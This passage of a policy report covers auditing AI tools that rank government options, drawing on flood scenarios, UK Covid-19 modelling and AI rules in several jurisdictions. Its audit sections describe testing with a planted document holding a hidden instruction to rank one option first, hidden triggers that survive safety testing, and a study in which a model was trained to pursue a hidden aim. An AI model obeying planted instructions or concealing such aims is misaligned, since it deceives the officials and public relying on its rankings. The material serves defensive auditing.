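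This is sensible advice, but most of the book's guidance on AI uses "should" or "consider", so a department can depart from it if it explains why. A department that rents a commercial language model often can't assess the training data, because the developer doesn't release it. The book also doesn't set a number of tests or include a procedure for checking a ranking of options.

Some departments have gone further. The energy department trains staff on a deliberately sabotaged model, and the tax authority has a small team that reviews other people's models. Mistakes still get through. The education department's checks missed an error in its 2024–25 school funding allocations, and it then published an independent review of the error.

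### Purpose, records and one number by hand

No official standard sets out the whole audit described below, which applies the AQuA Book's principles to the known faults of ranking tools. The audit starts with a written list of the decisions the tool may inform, the people who will use it and the time they will have. The governor's tool might be suitable for river floods with at least six hours' warning, but not for a dam failure or for deciding which town gets money to rebuild. Without this list, someone will eventually use the tool for a decision nobody tested it for, as the rail officials did with their model.

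The auditor then takes one past ranking and traces every option, score and weight back to a document or a person. The AQuA Book recommends logging each assumption with its effect, the reason for it and who signed it off. This log should include the weights. If the trail ends with "vendor default", the audit report should state that nobody in the department chose that weight. Data can also have a sunset date, after which somebody must refresh or review it. A sunset date on the levee map would at least prompt somebody to check whether the levee is still there.

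Next, the auditor runs the ranking again with the same inputs and model version. A tool that includes a language model won't always produce the same order, so the auditor should run it perhaps 20 times to see whether the original order was typical. If the vendor has withdrawn that model version, nobody can reproduce the ranking, and the department will have trouble defending the decision that drew on it.

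The auditor should recalculate at least one option's total by hand, writing down the unit at every step, and compare each setting in the tool with the one in the published guidance. Reproducing the tool's result isn't enough, because the result can be wrong in the same way each time. The rail model, for example, would have produced the same understated loans on every run. These two checks would probably have exposed both of its technical errors in a day or two.

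### A complete record of wrong answers

Tracing works only if the tool has kept records. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes a design with record-keeping built in. Each "skill" is a package for one kind of policy question, such as whether a plan complies with the rules. It has a version number and specifies which documents the model may search, what evidence an answer needs, which answers are allowed, when a human must review the case and what happens if evidence is missing. It also specifies what to record for auditors. When a policy changes, the organisation issues a new version, and the records still show which version produced each earlier answer.

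The team tested 13 methods on 600 tasks. The possible answers were "not allowed", "conditional" and "needs review". The review score in the table is the F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that needed a human with the share of cases needing a human that the method flagged. The last row, calculated from the published totals, shows what a rule that sent everything to a human would have scored.

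| Method | Correct answers | Review score (F1) | Required audit fields recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with document search | 49.8% | 0.695 | 81% |
| Policy-as-Skill with audit checks | 53.8% | 0.854 | 100% |
| The same, with fixed rules that can overrule the model | 61.2% | 0.820 | 100% |
| Always answering "needs review" and calling a human | 45.3% | 0.860 | – |

The new design's main advantage over ordinary document search was in deciding when to flag a case for human review, but on this measure it did no better than flagging every case. The score therefore doesn't show whether the design saved any reviewing, because a method that flagged almost every case could score about the same. A department would also need to know how many cases the design flagged unnecessarily. An auditor should compare any tool's score with that of a trivial rule, such as flagging every case, before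 relying on it.

The fixed rules show how an average can mislead. They changed 401 of the 600 answers, correcting 181 and making 137 correct answers wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from 150 tasks about conflicting policies, where the right answer was always "needs review". On the other 450 tasks, adding the rules cut accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues reasonably conclude that such rules should apply only where the policy is explicit. An audit can likewise approve a ranking tool for one kind of decision and reject it for another.

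The team also combined several measures into one readiness score and tried 286 sets of weights. A simple keyword search, which got only 28.5% of the answers right, came first under 33.9% of those sets. So if a department chooses between ranking tools by total score, its choice can depend on the weights, just as a governor's choice between flood options can.

The evidence for the design is limited. One expert set the correct answers, the 11 policy documents were short research samples, and the test used a single small model. None of the tasks involved ranking options. The record-keeping is still worth copying, but it does not ensure accuracy, since the version with audit checks recorded every required field and still got 46% of its answers wrong.

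### How many trials are enough?

Once the records are in order, the auditor can vary the wording of the request, the order of the options, the weights and which options are included, changing one thing at a time. The department should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as a different option coming first, because otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss every change as minor.

Some changes to the input should alter the ranking. If the forecast for the river rises from three metres to five and the tool still recommends waiting, the tool is at fault. A tool that always returned the same order would be useless, yet it would pass every test that changes only the wording, so the auditor also needs tests that change the facts.

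Passing every trial proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tool completes 60 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. A single failure in those 60 trials would raise that limit to nearly 8%, while 300 trials without a failure would lower it to about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an agency that produces 1,000 rankings a year would get about ten bad ones, which may be tolerable for road repairs but not for evacuations.

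The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 60 trials consist of six floods, each described in ten different ways. If the wording makes no difference to whether the tool handles a flood well, the auditor has in effect run only six trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. The auditor would learn much more by adding new floods than by adding new descriptions of the same six.

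The formula also does not apply to cases unlike those in the test. If all 300 trials concern slow floods in daylight, they provide little evidence about a flash flood at night.

### Other people's rankings and unfamiliar cases

For some of the cases, subject experts should rank the options before seeing the tool's order. Their ranking may also be wrong, but each disagreement gives the auditor something to investigate. The experts may know a fact that the tool lacks, or they may be using different weights. Asking them to rank the options again with the tool's weights helps to separate these explanations. If they add an option that the tool never listed, the problem is in the option set.

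Unfamiliar cases are hard to find because, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues point out, tasks that are new to a model may be familiar to the people who built the system around it. Their language model had not been trained on the 600 tasks, but the team had studied errors on those tasks while developing the fixed rules. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim that the model has never seen the test cases even if the vendor tuned the tool to pass them. To prevent this, the auditor should keep the cases from the vendor until the test is over.

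Some test cases should fall outside the pattern the developers had in mind. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a military system that developers reward for decisions consistent with existing doctrine, which may perform badly against an enemy whose irregular tactics the training data can hardly anticipate. For the governor's tool, the auditor could include a flood in which the usual evacuation road is closed, one in which doing nothing is best, and one in which the river gauge has failed. In the last case, a good tool would report that it lacks the data to rank the options.

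### False documents

A bad document can mislead a ranking tool that searches documents. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could corrupt a model's training data or feed the finished system misleading inputs, such as false sensor readings. The auditor can test for misleading inputs by preparing four versions of the same case file. The first is the original. The second adds a true and important document, such as an inspection report showing that the upstream gate is jammed. The third adds a false report that contradicts a reliable source. The fourth adds a document containing a hidden instruction to rank the gate first.

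The ranking should change in the second version. In the third, the tool should point out the contradiction, and in the fourth it should ignore the instruction. The test needs the true document because a tool that ignored all new information would avoid being misled but would also miss accurate evidence.

The tool can't be expected to detect a perfect forgery, but the auditor can find out how much damage one could do by removing each document in turn and rerunning the ranking. With 12 documents, this takes 12 runs, or a few times as many if the ranking varies by chance between runs. If evacuation ranks first only because of a single anonymous post about a crack in the levee, the governor should know this before ordering one.

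### Who else might be steering the ranking?

A vendor, a developer or an operator might want a particular option to win. To test for a vendor's influence, the auditor can describe two flood barriers with identical specifications, one made by the company that sells the software and one by a rival, and then swap the names. Each company should win about half the time. If the vendor's barrier wins 40 of 60 independent comparisons, chance is a poor explanation, because an unbiased tool would rank it first at least that often less than 1% of the time. The same test works for the language model's developer if some options involve buying its products.

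An operator's influence can be harder to see from outside. For example, a staff member might add a sentence to the tool's instructions stating that the governor prefers to avoid evacuations. The output might not reveal this, but anyone who read the instructions would quickly find it. How much an auditor can find therefore depends heavily on what they can access.

| What the auditor has | What this makes it possible to check | What may stay hidden |
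|---|---|---|
| Only the ability to submit cases and read rankings | Stability, bias towards named companies, reactions to false documents, performance on new cases | The cause of a fault, and behaviour that needs an unusual trigger |
| Instructions, weights, formula and data as well | Slanted instructions, arithmetic, filters that remove options, outdated records | What the model learned in training |
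| Logs of real use as well | Past rankings, model versions, use outside the approved decisions | Use that nobody logged, such as a private chatbot account |
| The model and its training records as well | Hidden aims, corrupted training data, test cases that the model had already seen | Anything the auditor's methods can't detect |

Even an auditor with only the first kind of access should use an ordinary official's account, because a vendor could otherwise supply a special version for the test.

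A trigger is a word or situation that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which people deliberately try to provoke it. Random sampling is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10,000, 300 random trials have about a 3% chance of including it.

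In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested how well auditors could find a hidden aim. They trained a language model to pursue one and gave the model to four teams that didn't know what the aim was. The three teams that could examine the model itself and its training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. Automated auditors that Anthropic later tried on the same model found the aim in fewer than half of their attempts.

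Four teams and one planted aim are far too few to give a reliable success rate. The teams also knew there was something to look for, whereas an auditor of a government tool would not. The result still suggests that if auditors could only send prompts to a model, a department should be cautious about any assurance that it has no hidden aims.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping the model's written reasoning for auditors to read. Auditors may find leads in it, such as an unnecessary mention of the vendor's product. But they can't rule out a motive just because it doesn't appear there.

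### What public auditors have examined

Public auditors have mostly looked at how agencies manage their algorithms. In 2021, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI framework with questions and procedures for auditors on governance, data, performance and monitoring. Much of it would suit a ranking tool, but auditors would still have to decide what good performance means for a ranking.

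In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only three of nine algorithms used by the Dutch government met all the court's basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to problems such as poor control over performance, bias and unauthorised access. Most of the nine handled individual cases, such as applications for benefits, so the result doesn't estimate how many ranking tools would fail. But it shows that an agency can use an algorithm for real decisions even if the algorithm doesn't meet basic requirements.

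A more recent audit shows how much thoroughness matters. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the city's regulator had found only one.

Amsterdam's evaluation of more than 30 language models comes closer to testing before use. Samson and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the city about how they choose models, and even technically skilled staff struggled to relate benchmark scores to their own work. Several said raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model. The city therefore converted the scores into ratings from one to five. The ratings are easier to read, but an official choosing a ranking tool would still need to know whether anyone had tested it on rankings.

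An audit has to cover both how well the tool ranks options and how the agency manages it. An agency could satisfy most of the management requirements in these audits and still have a tool that ranks options badly, while an excellent tool could end up like the rail model if the agency has no clear responsibilities.

### The screen, the users and an expiry date

Even a sound ranking can mislead if the screen presents it badly. The auditor should show the finished display to a sample of the officials who will use it and ask them how far the second option is behind the first, which options the software removed, and what would change the order. If most of them mistake a near tie for a clear lead, the display fails the test. The auditor should also plant some errors and check whether the same officials notice them under realistic time limits, since the audit covers the people and the tool together.

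The audit should end with limits of use that are specific enough for an official to tell whether a decision falls inside them. For example, it could limit a tool to river floods in a particular valley, with at least six hours' warning and a working gauge. An instruction to "use with caution" is too vague.

It should also list the events that make its findings invalid:

- The vendor updates or replaces the model.
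- Someone changes the instructions, the weights or the formula.
- Someone connects a new data source, or an existing one passes its sunset date.
- Officials start to use the tool for a new kind of decision.

A model update is the easiest of these to miss, because a vendor that runs the model on its own computers can change it without the department touching the software. The contract should lock the model version and require notice of any change.

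Repeating the full audit after every small change would be too expensive, and departments would probably stop doing it. A department could more practically keep a private set of perhaps 60 cases and rerun them after each change. It should decide in advance how many different first places would trigger a new audit. Some differences will be improvements, so somebody has to examine them, not just count them. Even if every first place stays the same, the new version could still be choosing differently in up to about 5% of similar cases, by the same arithmetic as before.

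## How can a ranking be checked while a crisis is under way?

An audit can only cover conditions that somebody foresaw. Suppose the governor's flood comes on a December night, when the river gauge has failed and snow has closed the evacuation road. She has less time and worse data than the auditors assumed. Her aim may change by the hour, from protecting homes to saving lives to keeping one hospital running, while the tool still uses the weights someone set in the spring. Everyone wants an answer, so asking for another run will be unpopular.

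The UK's modelling of Covid-19 is a well-documented case of checking under this kind of pressure, and much of the record is now public. An epidemiological model uses equations or simulated people to estimate how an infection spreads. Ministers relied on these models to compare courses of action, though the models weren't language models and didn't rank the options themselves. The fullest account is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), which draws on evidence from the ministers and scientists involved.

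The scientists faced difficulties much like the governor's. Early in 2020 they had too little data to determine how fast the virus spread or what share of infected people died. Wales had no model of its own and estimated its figures as roughly 5% of the UK's. Some requests for advice came with "almost impossible timescales". When a Welsh government scientist asked what the strategy was, he or she was told only that it was to reduce harm.

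### Several models, one statement

Teams from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and other universities ran separate models. They compared and challenged one another's results on a committee called SPI-M-O, which reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE then gave ministers one agreed statement in its minutes.

Analysts also combined some of the teams' numbers, including their estimates of R, the average number of people one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1. According to *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, a combined estimate can predict better than a single model, which is why weather forecasters combine models. Advisers in New Zealand and Italy compared several estimates of R without formally combining them. *Combining models to generate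 consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of combining models to hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths in England.

A combined figure can hide a disagreement that an official needs to see. If three teams estimate R at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, the average is 1.0, which means a stable epidemic, though none of the teams expects one. Averaging rankings can cause the same problem. If one model's order is evacuate, gate, wait, sandbags and another's is sandbags, gate, wait, evacuate, averaging the positions puts the gate first, although neither model ranked it first.

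Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that agreeing on a single statement took at most two days. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice by arguing that a prime minister who hears a range of opinions will ask his chief advisers which one to believe, and so end up relying on one person. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought that the single view gave ministers too few options and pushed them towards one course of action. Another member, Leon Danon, said that modellers from Imperial and the London School dominated the committee, and that this made its advice less robust.

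The UK Covid-19 Inquiry favoured consensus, but it wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and what causes the uncertainty. It also wants advisers to give decision-makers a range of options. For a ranking, this could be as little as two extra lines giving the runner-up and the best argument for it.

### Rerunning Imperial's code

Imperial College London's report of 16 March 2020 used CovidSim, a program that simulates individual people catching and passing on the virus. After Imperial published code for the report, Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, ran the code for Codecheck, a scheme he had co-founded to rerun the programs behind scientific studies. Imperial's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes him as saying, "I was able to reproduce the results".

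The check of CovidSim used a rewritten version of the program, not the one Imperial had used in March. According to the program's documentation, the new figures are close to the originals but do not match them because the rerun averages ten random runs, uses an open population dataset in place of a closed one, and includes a step that programmers had changed so that the same settings always give the same result. The check came more than two months after the report, well after lockdown began on 23 March.

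A study can be rerun quickly enough to check it during a crisis. *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008* (Eglen, 2020) approved a London School study of UK scenarios on 9 April, eight days after the date on the manuscript, although the analysis took several days to run. Another Imperial model, supplied with all its code and a ready-made computing environment, took only several hours (Eglen, 2020, *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*). For a third study, *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012* (Eglen, 2020) reports "qualitatively similar" results. Before rerunning a ranking, the checker should decide what counts as a match, such as the same option in first place.

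Eglen's work gave good evidence that Imperial's published figures followed from its method and assumptions, but it couldn't show that the assumptions were right.

A team of physicists in Edinburgh reran Imperial College's CovidSim model with the assumptions of March 2020 and got the predictions that the government had seen (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*). But they also found that CovidSim would have forecast the epidemic well only if Imperial had assumed a higher R0, the average number of people each case infects before immunity or precautions slow the spread. A small error in R0 grows with each round of infection. If each case infects 2.5 others, one case leads to about 9,500 new ones in the tenth round, and if each infects 3, to about 59,000. As with the rail model, every rerun with the same assumptions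 would have repeated the error.

Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* calls the Edinburgh work a confirmation, which is generous given what that work found about R0. A wrong input doesn't always produce a wrong ranking, though. A faster epidemic makes every option look worse, but it probably makes a lockdown look better relative to milder measures. Anyone checking a ranking needs to correct the doubtful input and see whether the first choice changes.

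### What nobody had modelled

The more serious gap in March 2020 was in the options being modelled. John Edmunds of the London School told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear to him that such measures were politically acceptable. Medley said in evidence reported by openDemocracy that the government wouldn't tell modellers its policies or what it would count as success, and that "we cannot make a policy-neutral model". Ministers presumably had less reason to consider a lockdown while nobody had worked out its effects. A language model's ranking could have the same gap if an official's prompt lists only the options that already seem acceptable.

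*Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, explains that SPI-M-O also left out economics and behaviour. The Treasury was supposed to cover the economy, but it had no estimate of the cost of having a lockdown or of not having one. A briefing for the chancellor in September 2020 called a short "circuit breaker" lockdown "catastrophic" but included no analysis of the economic damage from letting infections rise. Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said that there were too many unknowns for a reliable prediction. She may well have been right, but a paper that puts a heavy cost on one option and leaves out the cost of the other isn't neutral. An official can spot this in a minute by checking whether the paper assesses the cost of every option.

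Boris Johnson and other ministers also had trouble interpreting the results they did get. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers in general failed to distinguish a forecast, which estimates what will happen, from a scenario, which estimates what would happen under stated assumptions. That autumn, the government publicly justified a second lockdown partly with draft worst-case scenarios. When the deaths in those scenarios didn't occur, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for bad predictions. SPI-M-O wrote explanatory papers and lent two of its members to the government's Covid-19 Taskforce, but the misunderstandings persisted, which suggests that the middle of a crisis is a bad time to teach these ideas.

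Every line in an option ranking is a scenario, an estimate of what would happen if officials chose that option. The screen should show the condition along with the number, as in "twelve deaths if we open the gate", so that nobody reads it as a forecast of twelve deaths.

### How far the lessons reach

Some of this applies directly to language models, including the limits of reruns, the danger of leaving out options and the confusion between scenarios and forecasts.

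Other checks used on pandemic models are harder to apply to AI-generated rankings. The Edinburgh physicists could find R0 in CovidSim and change it. A language model that ranks options has no setting for how readily people obey evacuation orders, so a checker has to state a different assumption in the prompt and hope that the model applies it. University teams also built their own models, whereas many ranking tools may use the same few language models.

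SPI-M-O was overwhelmed by requests to model very specific policies, and someone had to choose which ones to run. A language model can answer fifty such requests in an hour, so officials need to record every wording they try, just as they need to record the weights they try.

### A day, an hour or a few minutes

The checks below are this report's own synthesis, based on the Covid-19 record and the tests in earlier sections. They have no official standing, and nobody has tested them as a set.

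| Time before the decision | Checks | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A day | People who haven't seen the tool's order rank the options and add any that are missing. Outsiders argue against the first choice. | Errors in data that everyone shares |
| An hour | Rerun with the options in other orders. Change the two most doubtful inputs, separately and together. Find out what would reverse first place. | Missing options and badly chosen weights |
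| Minutes | Use the tool only for options, and within limits, that officials approved beforehand. | Faults in the ranking itself |

When officials have a day to check a ranking, the main difficulty is finding people who will disagree with it. Johnson met dissenting scientists on 20 September 2020, six months after the first lockdown. The Government Office for Science keeps a register of experts and plans to refresh its selection process during 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026). Publishing the advice brings in critics nobody thought to invite. A statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's website (2024) praises this sort of "tell me why I am wrong" challenge, but SAGE didn't publish its minutes until 29 May 2020.

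Most checks that can be done in an hour are arithmetic. Varying one input at a time can miss a change in the ranking that appears only when two inputs change together. In the earlier table of flood outcomes, evacuating does 20 units of harm, and opening the gate does 15 if little water comes and 25 if much does. At a 60% chance of much water, opening the gate has an expected harm of 21, so evacuation ranks first. Lowering the chance to 55% cuts the gate's expected harm to 20.5, and evacuation still ranks first. It also stays first if the chance remains 60% but icy roads raise the harm of evacuating to 20.8. If both inputs change, opening the gate ranks first, with an expected harm of 20.5 against 20.8 for evacuating.

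If a language model produced the ranking, the checker can ask it what change would put a different option first. The checker should then make that change and run the ranking again, because the model's answer may not match what it does. One of these reruns should leave out any mention of the deadline, because in Payne's simulated crises GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

Nobody can judge a new ranking in minutes, so options need to be approved in advance, along with the conditions for using them. In the autumn, the governor might have approved three options in case the river rises above four metres, provided that the gauge works and the levee map is less than a month old. In December she checks those conditions and finds that the gauge has failed, so she can't use the tool and turns to the plan that doesn't depend on it. This rule is strict and will sometimes exclude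 a clever option that the tool has just generated, but unfamiliar options need the most checking, and she has no time to do it.

### When a second model agrees

Asking a second model is quick, and its agreement feels reassuring. Suppose that two models each pick the better of two options 80% of the time. In a share $s$ of cases, common data or training makes the second repeat the first one's answer, right or wrong. In the rest their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

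$$\frac{0.8\,[s + 0.8(1-s)]}{0.8\,[s + 0.8(1-s)] + 0.2\,[s + 0.2(1-s)]}.$$

This is 94% when the models share nothing, 86% when $s$ is a half, and 81% when $s$ is 0.9, which is barely better than one model alone. If both models read the same outdated levee map, their agreement on sandbags is almost no evidence.

Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement. In this example, it lowers the chance that the first model is right from 80% to 50%, whatever the value of $s$. A second model is therefore useful for finding possible errors, but its agreement should give an official little extra confidence.

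An agency can estimate beforehand how much the two models' errors overlap by running both on its private test cases. If each model fails on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both will fail on about 4%. If both fail on 12%, $s$ is about a half. Someone with different information, such as an engineer at the levee, can give a better second opinion than another model.

### What has to be ready

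These checks are possible only if the agency prepares before the river rises. It needs a frozen version of the model, instructions and formula, and nobody should update any of them during the crisis without rerunning the test cases, even to fix a fault. If the governor's aim changes, the weights may have to change too. Somebody should then sign the change and also run the ranking with the old weights, so that she can see how her new aim has altered the ranking.

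The software should log every input, output, model version and setting, including those from runs that officials discarded, and officials should record what they chose and why. People don't reliably reconstruct these details from memory. Public Health Wales advised the Welsh government on almost everything in early 2020 but has no complete record of that advice, and formal advice notes only began in October.

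A named person needs the power to stop the tool's use, and a deputy needs it while that person is asleep. The named person shouldn't be the commander whose operation depends on the tool's speed. Written triggers make it easier to decide when to stop, such as when identical runs give different first choices or the ranking relies on something a witness has just contradicted. Some rules let agencies waive safeguards in an emergency (see the next section), and the person with this power should know which waivers apply.

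A department can realistically stop using the tool only if it has a fallback, such as a printed plan, a telephone list and a few people who still rank options by hand. Lombardelli told the Inquiry that the Treasury had no "ready-made tool kit" for the pandemic, and Ben Warner, who advised Johnson on data, thought the government should build up people and structures for the next crisis, more than models. The Treasury also altered a simplified epidemic model meant for teaching. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to do this. A department without a fallback may similarly improvise with a chatbot.

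Exercises should include switching the tool off halfway through and timing how long staff take to resume work without it. According to the Cabinet Office, the UK has drafted a plan for each catastrophic risk that sets out how the government should make decisions. Such plans would be a good place to name who can stop a ranking tool.

### When checking costs lives

Many commanders would object that delay kills people too. They are right in some cases, and a rough inequality helps to tell which. Let $p$ be the chance that the first choice is wrong, $c$ the chance that a check replaces a wrong choice with a better one, and $G$ the harm this avoids on average. If the delay adds harm $D$, the check is worth making when

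$$p\,c\,G > D.$$

Suppose the tool's first choice is wrong 20% of the time, an hour's check corrects half of those errors, and each correction saves 30 lives. The check saves three lives on average, so it is worth doing if an hour's delay would lead to fewer than three deaths. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, the check saves 0.3 lives on average, and the governor should probably act at once. Real checks also sometimes overturn a good choice, which this calculation leaves out.

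Covid-19 gives an idea of how large $D$ can be. *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* restates, on the Inquiry's behalf, an estimate that a lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March could have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. Spread evenly over the week, that is about 3,300 deaths per day. At that rate, a two-day consensus process would have led to about 6,600 more deaths if it alone had delayed the lockdown.

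Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry considered the two days worthwhile. The two positions are compatible if ministers can act on provisional advice while the scientists keep checking. Some of the delay in March also came from too little checking for missing options. An earlier search might have prompted the modellers to study lockdowns sooner.

The commanders' objection is strongest when harm grows by the minute, no useful step can begin during the check, and the tool has a good record in similar cases. It is much weaker when officials can begin a step that would help under several of the options. The governor can send buses to the lower town while an analyst reruns the ranking, and call them back if the order changes. She can't undo the flooding of the farmland once the gate is open, so it may be worth waiting for a check before opening it, even if the buses can't wait that long. She should also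 ask whether the deadline is set by the rising river or by something that can usually be moved, such as a press conference.

### The review afterwards

The review should start within weeks, before people forget and vendors delete old versions of the tool. Reviewers can use the logs to compare what the tool ranked first, what officials chose and what they knew at the time. They should include decisions that turned out well, because the ranking may have been bad and the result lucky.

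They also need to look at the rejected options, including any that were suggested but never entered. Where the outcome depended on an outside event, such as the amount of water from the hills, they can estimate what each option would have done. Elsewhere they need a model, and its results can be overstated, as happened with the Covid-19 estimate. A summary of the Inquiry's report said that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. Connah later accepted that this was too definitive, and pointed out that the full report says "estimated" and "could have".

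GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson criticised the Inquiry for presenting speculative modelling as fact. Their complaint about the wording was fair, although an uncertain estimate is more useful than none. The same article attributes the 23,000 figure to the Imperial team, which had advised the government in March 2020. Heneghan had attended Johnson's meeting with dissenting scientists that September. A review of a ranking tool should therefore use at least one model from people who took no side during the crisis, and give a range of estimates for each rejected option.

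The people who gave the advice need to hear the result. One of SAGE's behavioural scientists said that the group's advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole", so its members had little chance to learn which parts had helped. The agency can also add the flood to its private test cases, along with the tool's original ranking, the reviewers' ranking and the options that nobody listed that night.

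## What do laws and official rules require?

Whether an agency has to test its ranking tool or keep records of its use depends on where the agency is, whom its decisions affect and how much its officials rely on the tool. This section compares the rules using three hypothetical tools, one that ranks climate policies for a minister, one that ranks flood responses for a governor, and one that ranks courses of action for a military commander.

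Critics often complain that lawmakers wrote most rules on government AI either for decisions about individuals, such as benefit claims, or for weapons, and that these rules leave out advice on policy options. This is largely true of the European Union and Canada, but only partly true of the United States, where the main gaps have other causes.

### Europe and Canada

The EU's AI Act defines AI broadly enough to include software that produces recommendations, but its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most of the specific uses listed within these areas concern individuals, such as marking a student's exam or assessing an asylum claim.

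The list doesn't include ranking climate policies for a minister. The flood tool is a closer case, because the list includes systems that set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and medical aid. A tool that only ranks evacuation against sandbags probably falls outside it. If the vendor also intends the tool to rank the streets that rescue boats should reach first, it is probably high-risk. The act does not cover the commander's tool as long as it is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a civilian ministry used it for flood planning, the act would apply to that use.

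Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and it mentions automation bias. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of these systems, including who might be harmed and what the body would do about it. Neither article mentions options left out of a ranking or the weights used to produce it.

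These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under Article 46, civil protection authorities facing an imminent threat to life can start using a high-risk system that hasn't been through the usual conformity assessment, provided they ask the regulator for permission during or soon after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs, though an evacuation based on those outputs might already be over.

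Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal institution uses a system to make an administrative decision about a client, such as on an immigration application, or to produce an assessment that contributes to the decision. It therefore covers software that only advises a caseworker, but not software that advises a minister on immigration policy. When the directive applies, the institution must publish an impact assessment, and a person must make the final decision in the cases with the greatest impact.

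One reason for drawing the line there is that somebody who is wrongly refused a visa has a specific injury and can appeal, whereas voters and parliament are supposed to hold a minister to account for a policy. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that US guidance on AI shapes whether people experience the technology as a helpful tool or "an unaccountable gatekeeper". But voters can't judge the influence of a ranking they have never heard of.

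### The British transparency standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect, or that deals directly with the public. The requirement isn't limited to decisions about individuals, so it could well cover a ranking that helped a minister choose a climate policy.

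The standard is government policy, not a statute, and it requires departments to describe their tools but not to test them. Departments can also withhold records on grounds such as national security. The standard depends on someone recognising that a tool had a significant influence, and a minister who asks an ordinary chatbot to rank policies probably won't think that this requires a public record.

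### How much reliance makes a "principal basis"?

The main rules for US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect in any of six areas. Some of these areas concern a person's rights or access to services such as housing. The others include human health, public safety, critical infrastructure and strategic assets, so a choice between flood responses would qualify even if it concerned no particular individual.

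The gap here comes from the words "principal basis", which the memorandum doesn't define. Under a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact decision without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A department could argue that the ranking wasn't a principal basis because it was only one of ten papers its secretary read. OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so human approval alone doesn't exempt the ranking. The memorandum also says that AI creates risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but the mandatory safeguards don't cover that use.

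A department could check how much its officials rely on a tool by having them write down their own first choice before they see the ranking. Suppose they do this for 20 decisions, and the tool ranks a different option first in eight. If they switch to the tool's top option in seven of those eight, the department will have difficulty arguing that the ranking isn't a principal basis for their decisions.

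An agency must test a high-impact AI tool before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Somebody in the agency who had no part in developing the tool must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the tool, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. If it can't comply, it must safely stop using the tool. These requirements are sound and overlap with much of the audit described earlier. But none of them mentions weights or missing options, and the requirement to offer appeals "when appropriate" mostly helps individuals.

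Several exclusions matter for rankings:

- The memorandum binds federal agencies only. A state governor's flood tool is outside it, while a similar tool at the Federal Emergency Management Agency is inside.
- Its definition of AI leaves out software whose behaviour people have defined entirely by rules. A TOPSIS spreadsheet with human scores is therefore outside, but the same formula with scores from GPT-4 is inside.
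- It doesn't cover AI that is a component of a national security system, a category that in US law includes systems for the command and control of military forces.
- Its high-impact rules don't bind intelligence agencies, though OMB encourages them to comply.
- Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People affected should be able to opt out where possible, but a town can't opt out of a ranking of its own flood defences.

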